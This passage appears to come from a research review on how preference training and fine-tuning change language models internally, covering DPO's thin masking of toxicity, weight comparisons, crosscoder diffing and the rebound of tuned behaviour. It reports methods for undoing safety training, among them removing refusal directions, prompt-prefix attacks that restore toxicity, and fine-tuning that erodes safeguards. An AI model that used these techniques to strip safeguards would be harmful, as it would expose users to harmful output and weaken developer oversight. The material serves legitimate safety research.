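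| Value vector | Activation before DPO | Change that reduces toxicity | Share in GPT-2 | Share in Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | Positive | Fires less | 6.9% | 25.4% |
| Toxic | Negative | Becomes more negative | 39.1% | 24.4% |
| Anti-toxic | Positive | Fires more | 3.2% | 24.6% |
| Anti-toxic | Negative | Becomes less negative | 50.9% | 25.5% |

The shares are relative to all neurons whose contribution to toxicity fell. These made up 58% of the neurons in GPT-2 and 52% to 53% in the other models. The remaining neurons changed in ways that increased toxicity, so DPO's benefit is the small difference between two large, opposing sums.

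The original explanation considered only the neurons in the first row. It also relied on nearly all neurons having slightly negative activations, as they do in GPT-2. In the three newer models, about half do. Neurons in these models multiply the usual activation by a second number that depends on the input and may be negative, so a negative activation no longer means a neuron is almost off.

### Testing the four groups

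The paper says that patching all four groups matches or exceeds DPO. Its own results support this in two of the four models.

| Model | Original toxicity | 256 toxic neurons patched | Four groups patched | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.139 | 0.210 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.278 | 0.241 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.260 | 0.245 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.138 | 0.191 |

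The GPT-2 scores differ from the earlier ones because Yang and colleagues used a different toxicity classifier. Patching reduces toxicity more than DPO does in GPT-2 and Mistral, slightly less in Gemma, and about 85% as much in Llama. (The paper's appendix lists Mistral's DPO score as 0.221, which doesn't change the comparison.) A drawback of patching is that it lowered a measure of GPT-2's overlap with real Wikipedia text from 0.193 to 0.170, while DPO left it nearly unchanged at 0.195.

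This test is easier to pass than it looks. The researchers chose the neurons after DPO, by checking whether each one's contribution to toxicity had fallen. Any neuron is either toxic or anti-toxic and either positive or negative, so the four groups include every neuron whose contribution fell. The patch therefore copies all the helpful changes and none of the harmful ones, so it is not surprising that it reduces toxicity a lot and beats DPO. When the researchers patched only the neurons that had changed in the harmful direction, toxicity in GPT-2 rose to 0.853.

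A second experiment avoids this problem because it uses no information from the DPO model. Yang and colleagues selected 55% of the neurons, favouring those most aligned with the probe, and changed their activations by 1% in whichever direction should reduce toxicity. The toxicity score fell to 0.203 in GPT-2, 0.241 in Llama, 0.216 in Gemma and 0.125 in Mistral, matching DPO in Llama and beating it in the other three. Overlap with Wikipedia text again fell in all four. Very small changes to many neurons are evidently enough to produce an effect as large as DPO's, though DPO itself does not necessarily change neurons this systematically.

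The changes that DPO made look much less orderly. The correlation between a neuron's shift in activation and its alignment with the probe was at most 0.004 in every model, and the paper describes the shifts as largely random. But Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, measured the size of each shift, ignoring its sign, and found the largest shifts in the neurons most aligned with the toxic direction and in those most opposed to it. Both results can be right, because a U-shaped relationship may have no linear correlation.

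Toxicity may also correspond to more than one direction. In GPT-2, Yang and colleagues used three directions, roughly corresponding to swearing, mild insults and sexual terms. About three-quarters of the value vectors were toxic along one of these directions and anti-toxic along another, so the neurons no longer fell into clear groups.

### What survives the correction

DPO barely changed the toxic weights. In all four models, the MLP value vectors from before and after training had a cosine similarity of about 0.99. Yang and colleagues therefore agree with the earlier paper that DPO masks the capability for toxic output, and they describe the mask as thin. But the simple explanation that the model bypasses a handful of toxic neurons fails.

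The mask also differs from the wrappers in the toy counting models, where deleting 5 to 15 neurons could restore an old skill. A change spread this widely can still be a wrapper, but it gives developers no small component to inspect or guard. Yang and colleagues suggest that small disruptions anywhere in the network might therefore bring toxic behaviour back, but they did not test this.

The sources of toxic language are in different layers in different models, so a map of toxic neurons from one model is a poor guide to another. In *Where Does Toxicity Live?*, Beniwal and Singh (2026) compared how five chat models with 1 to 3 billion parameters process toxic and neutral text. The strongest signals were in the first few layers of TinyLlama but around layers 19 to 23 of Llama 3.2 3B. Editing the MLP weights in these layers reduced toxic output by about 6 percentage points in both models, while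 editing the attention weights alone increased it by about 4 points.

### Why the weights change so little

Lee and colleagues suggested that the changes are small because DPO penalizes departing from the reference model, a frozen copy of the original. DPO is derived from an objective that rewards preferred replies but subtracts β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the reference model. On this view, DPO preserves most of the original model by design, which keeps its language ability but leaves the toxic behavior only thinly masked. Yang and colleagues give the same explanation, and tuned a KL weight for each model to keep its general language scores close to the original's.

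The penalty can't be the whole reason the weights changed so little, because it applies to the model's outputs and does not directly limit its weights. A large change in the weights may barely affect the output. The low learning rate and short training offer another explanation. Lee and colleagues used a learning rate of one millionth and four pairs per update, so 6,000 pairs amount to about 1,500 updates. Their optimizer typically moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each update, so even a weight that moved in the same direction every time would change by only about 0.0015. This makes a cosine similarity above 0.99 much less surprising.

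*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) provides the best test of the penalty explanation. The researchers compared publicly released models before and after training with seven preference and reinforcement learning methods. Some of the preference methods use no reference model. The researchers counted a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001.

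| Method | Starting model | Reference penalty | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Tulu 3 8B | Yes | 81.4% |
| DPO | Tulu 3 70B | Yes | 95.2% |
| KTO | Eurus 7B | Yes | 96.0% |
| KTO | Llama 3 8B | Yes | 81.2% |
| SimPO | Llama 3 8B Instruct | No | 86.5% |
| ORPO | Mistral 7B | No | 76.9% |

SimPO left more weights unchanged than DPO did in the 8-billion-parameter Tulu model, even though SimPO has no penalty. The comparison is rough because the models also differ in their data and settings, but Mukherjee and colleagues found in further experiments that the penalty had limited impact. They think weights stay unchanged mainly because the training text is close to what the model already tends to write, so little change is needed. The GPT-2 experiment fits this explanation, because GPT-2 had written all the preferred replies itself.

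Instruction tuning changed far more weights than DPO, leaving only 6% to 15% of them unchanged in the released models examined. The finding that DPO barely changes the weights is therefore little evidence about earlier stages of training, which may alter many more of them.

These percentages need careful interpretation. The models store weights in a coarse 16-bit format, so some updates may have been too small to register. As with low-rank adapters, a small change in the wrong place could also disable an ability.

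### Larger models and other methods

In the models that Mukherjee and colleagues studied, only a minority of the weights changed, but they were spread across nearly every layer and weight matrix. *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that standard DPO distributes its updates fairly evenly across layers. These findings agree with the correction to the GPT-2 study and extend the evidence of widespread change to a 70-billion-parameter model, though they cover only the weights. Neither paper traced how such changes suppress toxicity.

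The effect of preference training on a model's predictions may appear only near the end of the network. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) read off the next word that Pythia-1B, a small open model, would have predicted after each layer. The DPO version's predictions differed from the original's only in the last three layers, where the probability of a toxic word fell from 0.16 to 0.13. Small changes in early layers could still have caused this difference, because their effects build up across layers.

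A bolder claim is that DPO adds roughly the same vector to the model's activations whatever the prompt. Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *D-STEER*, start from an identity for the final hidden state h:

log π(y₊ | x) − log π(y₋ | x) = h · (e₊ − e₋),

where y₊ and y₋ are now single next words and e₊ and e₋ are their output vectors. To favour the first word, training can push h in the direction e₊ − e₋. But this direction is different for every pair of words, so the identity does not imply one direction for all prompts. *MetaSteer* (2026) states the idea more cautiously, as a local approximation for a fixed pair of words.

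The evidence for a single shared direction is therefore experimental. Raina and colleagues report that, in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the shifts DPO caused on individual prompts were nearly parallel to their average, and that subtracting this average almost restored the model's earlier behaviour. The widespread weight changes could still produce this result, since thousands of them may add up to a similar shift on many prompts. Lee and colleagues also saw a consistent shift at layer 19 of GPT-2.

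Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues ran a related test with much weaker results. At each layer, they calculated the average difference in activations between the original model and the DPO model, then removed that direction while the model was generating text. In GPT-2 medium, toxicity rose from 0.224 to 0.315, compared with 0.513 before DPO. In Gemma 2B, it rose only from 0.244 to 0.248, compared with 0.486 before DPO. This suggests that reversing DPO is not always so simple, but it does not refute the single-vector account, because removing a direction differs from subtracting a fixed vector.

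Another attack used an automated search for prompt prefixes that would make the DPO model's internal activations resemble those of the original model. In GPT-2 medium this raised toxicity from 0.224 to 0.660, well above the original model's level, but in Gemma 2B it raised toxicity only from 0.244 to 0.269. DPO may therefore be harder to undo in newer models than in GPT-2. A failed attack does not show that a model has lost the capability for toxic output, however, since another attack might succeed.

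The same paper also tests REPO, a method meant to remove the toxic representations themselves. REPO trains a small classifier to distinguish the internal states produced by toxic and non-toxic text, while training the language model to make them indistinguishable. Its changes were larger than DPO's small, diffuse ones and were concentrated in the later layers and on the toxic words. After REPO, the prompt attack barely moved the scores, from 0.206 to 0.208 in GPT-2 medium and from 0.215 to 0.217 in Gemma 2B. Removing the toxic direction still raised GPT-2's score to 0.308, almost as high as after DPO, so the erasure was incomplete in that model.

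The source of the preference labels can also affect how well probes can detect toxicity inside the model after training. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) used DPO with labels from either a text classifier or probes on the model's own activations. Toxicity fell from 0.23 to 0.11 with the classifier's labels and to 0.14–0.15 with the probes' labels. After training with labels from ten probes, newly trained probes could still separate toxic from non-toxic text almost perfectly, scoring 0.992 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

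## Comparisons of large base models with their tuned versions

The toxicity studies examined one behaviour under one training method. Other researchers have run released chat models and their base models on the same inputs and checked which parts of their internal workings still match. The results are harder to interpret than those from the counting models, but they concern the kind of models that countries build on.

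*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares base and tuned models on factual knowledge, truthfulness, refusal and confidence. It mainly covers Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, each as a base model, an instruction-tuned version and the developer's final chat model.

### Where models carry facts

To find where a model carries factual knowledge, the researchers paired true statements with false ones, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They asked the model whether each was true and saved its residual stream at every layer and token of the true statement. Then they ran the false statement again, swapping in one saved vector at a time. A swap that raised log[P(TRUE)/P(FALSE)] indicated that the model carried relevant knowledge at that layer and token.

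The resulting maps were nearly the same across models. Across seven sets of statements, the correlation between the base and chat versions of Llama was at least 0.98. The only real exception was the instruction-tuned Mistral model on negated Spanish translations, where the correlation was −0.08. Du and colleagues attribute this to the model's poor performance on the task, since it gave false statements an average 78% probability of being true.

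The method partly explains the high correlations. Before comparing the maps, the researchers set every score in the lower half of the range to zero and rounded the rest to ten levels, which removes noise but also hides small differences. Even so, scores at single positions sometimes differed by half the full scale. The swaps show where information passes through the network as the model processes a statement, which may not be where the weights store it.

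Vectors from the base model almost always worked when swapped into the tuned model, but vectors from the tuned model often failed in the base model. Tuning seems to have kept the old representations usable while adding new ones.

### Truth carries over better than refusal

Du and colleagues computed a truthfulness direction in a model's residual stream by subtracting its average activation on false statements from its average on true ones. Used as a probe on the chat version of Llama, the base model's direction classified statements from six sets with 81% to 99% accuracy, and was never more than 2.3 percentage points worse than the chat model's own direction. Adding or subtracting the base model's direction also flipped the chat model's answers between TRUE and FALSE about as well as the chat model's own direction did.

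They found a refusal direction in the same way, from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. Removing this direction from the activations should stop a model from refusing harmful requests, while adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones.

| Requests and change made | Llama 3.1 8B chat | Gemma 2 9B chat | Qwen 1.5 0.5B chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, no change | 98% refused | 98% | 85% |
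| Harmful, own direction removed | 1% | 0% | 4% |
| Harmful, base model's direction removed | 95% | 87% | 13% |
| Harmless, no change | 0% | 2% | 3% |
| Harmless, own direction added | 100% | 75% | 68% |
| Harmless, base model's direction added | 8% | 9% | 27% |

The paper concludes that tuning changes the refusal direction and that the base model's version transfers poorly. This is clear for Llama and Gemma but much less clear for Qwen, where removing the base model's direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 85% to 13%. Results for the instruction-tuned Llama model are also mixed. Adding the base model's direction made it refuse 85% of harmless requests, compared with 59% in the base model itself, but removing that direction did not affect its refusals of harmful ones.

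Refusal also existed to some extent before tuning. The base version of Llama already refused 21% of harmful requests, if any reply that opens with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" counts as a refusal. Tuning made refusal far more common and, in most of the models tested, changed how the network produces it.

These results fit the distinction between capability and disposition, since refusal changed more than the representation of facts or truth. (The truthfulness direction is not a tendency to tell the truth. A model could represent a statement as false and still assert it.)

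### Confidence and the limits of comparing weights

Chat models are often more confident than their base models. Du and colleagues tested whether "entropy neurons" explain the difference. These last-layer neurons have large output weights and make the model's word scores more or less spread out, but they barely affect which word ranks first. In each model, the researchers took the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest output weights and, from those, picked the ten with the most even effect across the vocabulary.

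In five pairs of base and tuned models, eight to ten of the entropy neurons were the same, with nearly identical weights. The paper therefore rules them out as the source of the difference in confidence. That conclusion is too strong, because the paper compared the neurons' weights but not how strongly they fire. Entropy neurons could keep their weights and still fire differently, as the toxic neurons in GPT-2 did after DPO.

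### Does tuning improve an old circuit or build a new one?

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Shaham and colleagues, 2024) looks closely at one skill, keeping track of objects in seven boxes. After a description such as "the apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", the model had to complete "Box F contains the". The researchers compared the original Llama 7B with three models built from it. Two of these had been trained on arithmetic, which has nothing to do with boxes, but they were much better at the task than the original.

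In the original model, the researchers traced the skill to a circuit of 72 attention heads in four groups. One group collects information about the structure of the text, another detects the position of the right box, a third passes that position on, and the last looks up the object there. To test the circuit alone, they replaced the output of each attention head outside the circuit with its average.

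| Model | Further training | Accuracy of whole model | Accuracy with the 72 heads only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | None | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna 7B | User conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat 7B | Arithmetic, low-rank adapter | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat 7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

Guessing would score 14%, and random sets of the same number of heads scored about zero. The old circuit therefore accounts for most of the skill in all three tuned models, and it works better in the arithmetic models than it did in the original. But when the researchers searched for a circuit from scratch in each arithmetic model, they found 175 heads, including roughly all of the original ones, so the old circuit doesn't account for everything.

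Prakash and colleagues also copied the output of particular attention heads from the arithmetic models into the original model while both processed the same text. Copying only the heads that look up the object raised the original model's accuracy to that of the arithmetic models. The added heads did the same jobs as the old ones, so the researchers conclude that fine-tuning strengthened an existing mechanism.

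That seems right for this task, though "the same circuit" refers to the heads' positions, not their weights. All the feed-forward layers also stayed on, so some of the improvement could come from them. The original model was already fairly good at the task, so the result may not extend to tasks that a model starts out bad at.

### How a crosscoder compares two models

A circuit study can only find changes in skills the researchers thought to test. Model diffing tries to avoid this limit by comparing the internal features of two models and listing those that only one of them has. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced a tool for this from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models.

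The crosscoder is a separate, smaller network trained on the activations of both models. It rests on the idea that an activation vector is approximately a sum of a few feature vectors, each standing for one concept, chosen from a very long list. For a given piece of text, let fⱼ be how active feature j is. The crosscoder approximates

base activation ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ bⱼ and chat activation ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ cⱼ,

leaving out constant terms. Both models share the same fⱼ, but each has its own vector for the feature, bⱼ or cⱼ. During training, the crosscoder tries to make both approximations accurate while keeping the total of fⱼ(‖bⱼ‖ + ‖cⱼ‖) small, so that only a few features are active at a time.

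If a feature is useful only for the chat model, its base vector should shrink towards zero. Researchers therefore compare the two lengths using

Δⱼ = ½ [1 + (‖cⱼ‖ − ‖bⱼ‖) / max(‖cⱼ‖, ‖bⱼ‖)],

which is 0 when only the base model has the feature, 0.5 when the lengths are equal, and 1 when only the chat model has it. A common rule is to call a feature "chat-only" if its score is at least 0.9.

Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. Of a million features, only four to five thousand were specific to each model. Almost all the shared features pointed in nearly the same direction in both models, but for a few thousand the directions were unrelated or opposed. They suspected that in these cases the tuned model was using an old concept in a new way. They presented these results as preliminary and couldn't readily interpret most of the model-specific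 features.

### Shared features that look new

Some of those differences may not have been real. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) showed that the original method for training crosscoders can make a feature look chat-only even though the base model has it too.

One cause is "complete shrinkage," which can happen when both models use a concept but the base model uses it more weakly. Training penalizes the length of bⱼ, so the crosscoder may do better overall by setting bⱼ to zero, even though it then approximates the base model slightly less well. The concept is then missing from the base model's list of features even though the base model still uses it.

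The other cause, latent decoupling, comes from how the penalty is summed. If a concept has a vector of length 1 in both models, a single shared feature incurs a penalty of f(1 + 1) = 2f. Two separate features, one for each model, incur f(1 + 0) + f(0 + 1), which is also 2f. The penalty therefore doesn't favor the shared version, and if the crosscoder splits the concept, the chat model's feature will look like something that model learned in tuning.

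To catch both errors, Minder and colleagues measured how much of each supposedly chat-only feature they could find in the base model's activations. They chose the multiple β that made βfⱼcⱼ fit those activations best, did the same for the chat model, and divided the base model's β by the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. To tell the two errors apart, they also calculated separate ratios for the part of the base model's activations that the crosscoder had captured and the part it had missed. On Gemma 2 2B, the original method produced 3,176 chat-only features, and most failed these tests.

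A different training rule largely fixed the problem. It keeps a fixed number of the strongest features across a batch of texts and doesn't penalise the length of their vectors, so splitting a shared concept into two features uses up two places instead of one. Most of the chat-only features found this way passed the tests. They included features for questions about the model's own feelings, false claims by the user, and several kinds of request that the model refuses.

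The researchers then tested whether these features affect behaviour. They added the features to the base model's activations at the middle layer, passed the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how far the predictions were from the chat model's own. Near the start of a reply, adding the more chat-specific half of the features closed 50% of the gap, while adding the other half closed 6%. But over whole replies, adding every feature in the crosscoder closed only 59%, so the method missed much of what tuning changed.

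Much of the difference was concentrated at the formatting markers that separate the user's messages from the model's replies. About 40% of the chat-only features fired mainly on these markers. Using the chat model's activations there and the base model's everywhere else worked at least as well as adding the more chat-specific half of the features.

Crosscoders can also err in the opposite direction, by missing features that belong to only one model. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, point out that a standard crosscoder tends to favour features that help describe both models. They reserved part of the feature list for each model, which recovered more of the real differences in artificial data but also produced more false alarms. In real models, they found some political features this way. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights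 on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, found that features exclusive to one model tend to fire often and mix several meanings, which makes them hard to interpret.

The number of new features found therefore depends a good deal on the crosscoder used. Even a feature that passes every test may not be a new concept. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a concept learned in tuning from an old one that now fires in different situations, which is the distinction that matters for the wrapper theory.

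### What reinforcement learning changes in the weights

Mukherjee and colleagues, who found that DPO leaves most weights unchanged, also compared weights before and after reinforcement learning for mathematics and reasoning. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero this way directly from a base model for more than 8,000 steps, and 86% of the weights stayed the same. The smallest unchanged share for any model or method in the study was 68.5%, in a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model.

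The researchers also trained a model normally, noted which weights had changed, and repeated the training with all the others frozen. In an experiment with a reinforcement learning method called PRIME, 90.5% of the weights ended up the same in both versions, and the version with frozen weights scored 72.2% on a mathematics test, against 69.8% for the other. The close match is not very surprising, since the frozen weights had barely changed in the first run. Training with a different random seed also changed many of the same weights. The overlap was about 60%, compared with 37% expected by chance, so something about the pretrained model seems to influence where the changes occur.

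Changing a minority of a model's weights can still be a large and complex change. In a model with 7 billion parameters, 23% of the weights is about 1.6 billion numbers. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the changes to each weight matrix were nearly full-rank, meaning they were not confined to a few directions, as the changes made by a low-rank adapter are. However, rank counts a direction no matter how slight the change along it, so scattered tiny changes could also produce this result. Neither the number of changed weights nor the rank of the changes shows what the changed weights do.

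### Whether reinforcement learning adds reasoning ability

Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at mathematics, but researchers disagree about whether it teaches new reasoning or makes the model more reliable at reasoning it could already do. Yue and colleagues (2025) questioned whether it adds any ability beyond the base model's. For a national developer, the answer affects how much choosing a foreign base model limits what the finished model can do.

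The sceptical argument relies on giving both models many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 2% of attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solves one in 50% of attempts and never solves the other. With a single attempt per problem, the average success rate rises from 2% to 25%. With 200 attempts per problem, the base model has a 98% chance of solving each one, while the trained model will almost certainly solve only the first. If real models show this pattern, training has made some of the base model's solutions more likely and others less likely, without enabling it to solve new problems.

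One reply is that allowing many attempts also rewards lucky guesses. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a model that guesses at random has a 63% chance of being right at least once in 1,000 tries. A correct answer is weak evidence of reasoning unless somebody checks the steps that led to it. Another reply is that the training was too short. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues argue that prolonged reinforcement learning does expand the range of problems a model can reason through.

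A base model that solves a problem once in a million attempts would need nearly 700,000 tries for an even chance of success. By a strict definition it has the capability, but nobody could use it. For such a model, whether training "revealed" the ability or "created" it depends largely on how often a model must succeed to count as having the ability. The weight comparisons can't settle this either, since a change to 14% of the weights could reveal an existing ability or create a new one.

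### From similarity to inheritance

A tuned model may closely resemble its base model inside without having inherited the base model's values. Prakash and colleagues come close to inferring one from the other when they suggest that starting from safe and unbiased base models would greatly reduce the risk of fine-tuning introducing new biases or dangerous behaviours, but their evidence concerns how a model keeps track of objects in boxes.

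High similarity between activations is weak evidence that tuning changed little, because a small difference can reverse an answer. Suppose the final activation vectors of a base model and its tuned version both have length 50 and a cosine similarity of 0.99. The distance between them is 50 × √(2 − 2 × 0.99), or about 7. If that difference lies along a direction of length 1 that separates "yes" from "no", it shifts the log-odds of the answer by the same amount. A model that gave "yes" odds of 30 to 1 would now give "no" odds of about 39 to 1. These numbers are invented, and real differences rarely align so closely with one such direction, but training pushes them towards directions that change the answer. Many small shifts across the network can also add up to a large change, as they did when DPO reduced toxicity.

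The base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B store simple facts in almost the same places and represent truth in almost the same direction, yet the base version refuses 21% of harmful requests and the chat version refuses 98%. The similarities in how they handle facts and truth give no reason to expect this difference.

High similarity between a tuned model and its base may not show that a trait came from the base. Jiralerspong and Bricken used a crosscoder's shared features to translate a direction that makes Llama flatter users into the activations of Qwen3 8B. It made Qwen flatter users in much the same way, although different companies trained the two models. Separately trained models can evidently develop similar representations, perhaps because they learn from similar text. If a national model built on Llama or Qwen has such a feature, it could have come from the foreign base, but a model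 trained from scratch at home might have had it too.

The similarity between base and tuned models shows that what the model learned in pretraining is still available. The base model's representations of facts still work after tuning, and its circuits still perform most of the computation on at least one task. Only a behavioural experiment can show whether they govern what the model says on a contested question. The most direct one would give two different foreign base models the same local training and test whether the trait depends on the base or the training.

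## How quickly suppressed behaviour returns with further training

Comparing a tuned model with its base can show that old representations remain, but not how easily they could control the model's behaviour again. Reverse fine-tuning can test this, and in the small counting and story-writing models the old behaviour usually returned quickly. Studies of larger models have examined why this happens and what kind of further training is enough to cause it.

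### Training as data compression

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) call tuned models "elastic", meaning that further training tends to pull them back towards what they learned in pretraining. They attribute this to the pretraining data being so much larger than the tuning data. Later researchers have both built on and disputed this explanation.

Their argument starts from the fact that a model that predicts text well can also compress it. If the model gives the next token a probability p, an ideal code needs −log₂ p bits to record it, which is one bit when p is 1/2 and about ten bits when p is 1/1,000. Training minimises the average number of bits, so training on several datasets means looking for one code that suits them all. A model of limited size can't fit every dataset perfectly, and the total code length is shortest when the code favours the largest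 one.

Call the pretraining data D₁, the tuning data D₂ and some later training data D₃, and write |D| for the size of a dataset. The theorem uses two ratios:

k = |D₁| / |D₂|, which is much larger than 1, and l = |D₃| / |D₂|, which is much smaller than 1.

It also needs a measure of how well the model compresses each dataset. Ji and colleagues use γᵢ = log M − cᵢ, where cᵢ is the compressed length of dataset i divided by its original length, and M is the number of distinct responses in their simplified picture of the dataset. The theorem is then

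dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl).

Here d/dl is the rate of change as the later training data grows, and Θ means "proportional to, within constant factors". Both rates of change are positive, which Ji and colleagues take to mean that compression gets worse on both datasets. (Their definition as printed implies the reverse, since better compression makes cᵢ smaller and γᵢ larger. The argument needs their reading, not the printed formula.)

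Suppose the pretraining data has 1 trillion tokens and the tuning data has 100 million, a ratio k of 10,000. A developer then trains the model on another 1 million tokens, so the ratio l of new data to tuning data is 0.01. If this raises the model's loss on the pretraining text by 0.00001 bits per token, it should raise the loss on the tuning data by roughly 0.1 bits per token. In both cases, the number of tokens times the increase in loss is 10 million bits. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

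The theorem is weaker evidence than the experiments. It has a serious gap because it describes a model trained on all three datasets together, ignoring their order. In practice, developers tune a model after pretraining, and the most recent data has far more influence than its share of the total. Otherwise, tuning on 100 million tokens after pretraining on a trillion would hardly change the model. The proof also assumes that the responses in all three datasets follow the same heavy-tailed probability distribution, an assumption that Ji and colleagues name as their main theoretical limitation.

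### Training backwards and forwards

Ji and colleagues predicted "resistance", meaning that it should be easier to train a model back towards its pretrained state than further away from it. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B on three datasets, one each for general instructions, truthful answers and safe conversation. They split each dataset into three equal parts and saved a checkpoint after training on each part. Then they trained earlier checkpoints on the responses of later ones, and vice versa, and compared the training losses.

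Training backwards gave the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, though the smallest gap was 0.0002. Between the first and last checkpoints of Llama 2 7B, the loss on general instructions was 0.167 backwards and 0.235 forwards. On safe conversation the losses were almost equal, at 0.285 and 0.288.

Earlier exposure could explain this result without any pull from pretraining. The later checkpoint was trained from the earlier one, so training it backwards returns it to behaviour it has already shown, whereas the earlier checkpoint has never behaved like the later one. A fairer test would add a model that behaves like the later checkpoint but was trained differently, for example on the three parts in a different order. The comparison also uses different text in each direction. If the earlier checkpoint's responses are more predictable, any model will have a lower loss on them.

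### Rebound after more tuning

The other prediction, called "rebound", was that the further developers tune a model, the faster it should revert. To test this, Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive film reviews, then on between 100 and 2,000 negative ones. A classifier measured how often the reviews the models wrote were positive. Models trained on more positive reviews started with higher scores, but after a small number of negative reviews their scores had fallen faster and ended up lower than the other models' scores. The decline then slowed. A similar experiment with safe and unsafe conversations gave the same pattern.

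The initial fall was also faster in larger Qwen models (of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters) and in versions of TinyLlama pretrained on more data. Rebound also appeared when the researchers used DPO for the reversal.

The theorem does not obviously predict the main result. A larger tuning set makes k smaller, so the tuned behaviour should weaken less relative to the pretraining text, not more. Ji and colleagues instead say the initial fall is fast because a heavily tuned model is further from its pretrained state, like a spring stretched further.

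The experiment does not show that the models were returning to their pretrained state. The new data consisted of negative reviews, so a model that simply learned from it would also become more negative. When the researchers reversed the order and trained on negative reviews first, the models rebounded towards positive ones. This rules out an explanation based on something special about positive text, but it leaves open whether pretraining pulls the models back.

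### A pull that depends on the model's current state

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer an account in which the pull comes from the model's current output. Let s be the probability that the model gives a desired kind of reply, such as a positive review. In the simplest case, where the reply is one word and training on one example doesn't spill over to others, the change in s during a training step is proportional to

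s(1 − s)[(1 − s) Σ bᵢ² − s Σ aᵢ² + Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)qᵢ].

Here aᵢ is the probability of word i among the model's desired replies, bᵢ is its probability among the undesired ones, and qᵢ is its frequency in the new training data. Huang and colleagues call the first two terms the rebound force and the last the driving force.

Suppose the model gives a desired reply 90% of the time (s = 0.9) and spreads each kind of reply evenly over ten words. Each sum of squares is then 0.1, and the rebound force is 0.1 × 0.1 − 0.9 × 0.1 = −0.08, which pushes s down. If the model always used the same word for its desired replies, Σ aᵢ² would be 1 and the force would be −0.89. If s were instead 10%, with both kinds of reply evenly spread as before, the force would be +0.08 and would push s up. The formula has no term for the pretraining data. Any strongly one-sided state is easy to reverse, especially when the model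 has learned to express it in only a few ways.

Huang and colleagues tested these predictions on Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 8B. Undesirable behaviour they had trained into the models disappeared after a few steps on ordinary data, just as desirable behaviour disappeared after training in the opposite direction. Models tuned on less varied data reverted faster. Unlike Ji and colleagues, they found that models reverted quickly however long the original tuning had lasted.

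They also found that earlier training leaves a trace that doesn't show in the model's behaviour. In one experiment, they trained models on positive reviews for different lengths of time, then on negative ones until their scores were about the same as the pretrained model's. The models now behaved alike, but when they were trained on positive reviews again, those with more training in the first stage learned faster. This is the exposure effect that could explain the resistance test. Huang and colleagues argue that elasticity does not account for it because, under elasticity, a model's history should make no difference once its score is back at the starting point.

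Huang and colleagues' theory is also unproven. They could not measure its two forces directly in large models, and say only that their experimental results are consistent with it. The theory covers supervised fine-tuning with limited data and does not yet extend to preference methods such as DPO. Still, the two accounts have considerably different practical implications for a national developer. If Ji and colleagues are right, local training always has to work against the foreign pretraining. If Huang and colleagues are right, more varied local training data should make the new behaviour last longer, and a later developer could quickly restore it if it faded.

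### Loss of safety training by accident

Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can unintentionally weaken a model's safety training. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, found this in several open-weight chat models and used elasticity to explain it. Some training examples weakened safety more than others, and if elasticity is the cause, those examples should also bring the model's outputs closer to those of its pretrained original.

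Training on the more damaging examples left both models somewhat closer to their pretrained versions than training on the less damaging ones did. The KL divergence from the pretrained model was 0.14 rather than 0.18 in Qwen 2.5 7B, and 0.51 rather than 0.68 in Llama 3.1 8B. But even after training on the more damaging examples, Llama was still much closer to the chat model it started from, with a divergence of 0.14. Bach and colleagues also checked whether these examples moved the weights back towards their pretrained values. They found a weak effect in the last layer and none in the middle layers, and call the finding preliminary. Harmless fine-tuning can therefore weaken a safeguard without returning the model to its pretrained state.

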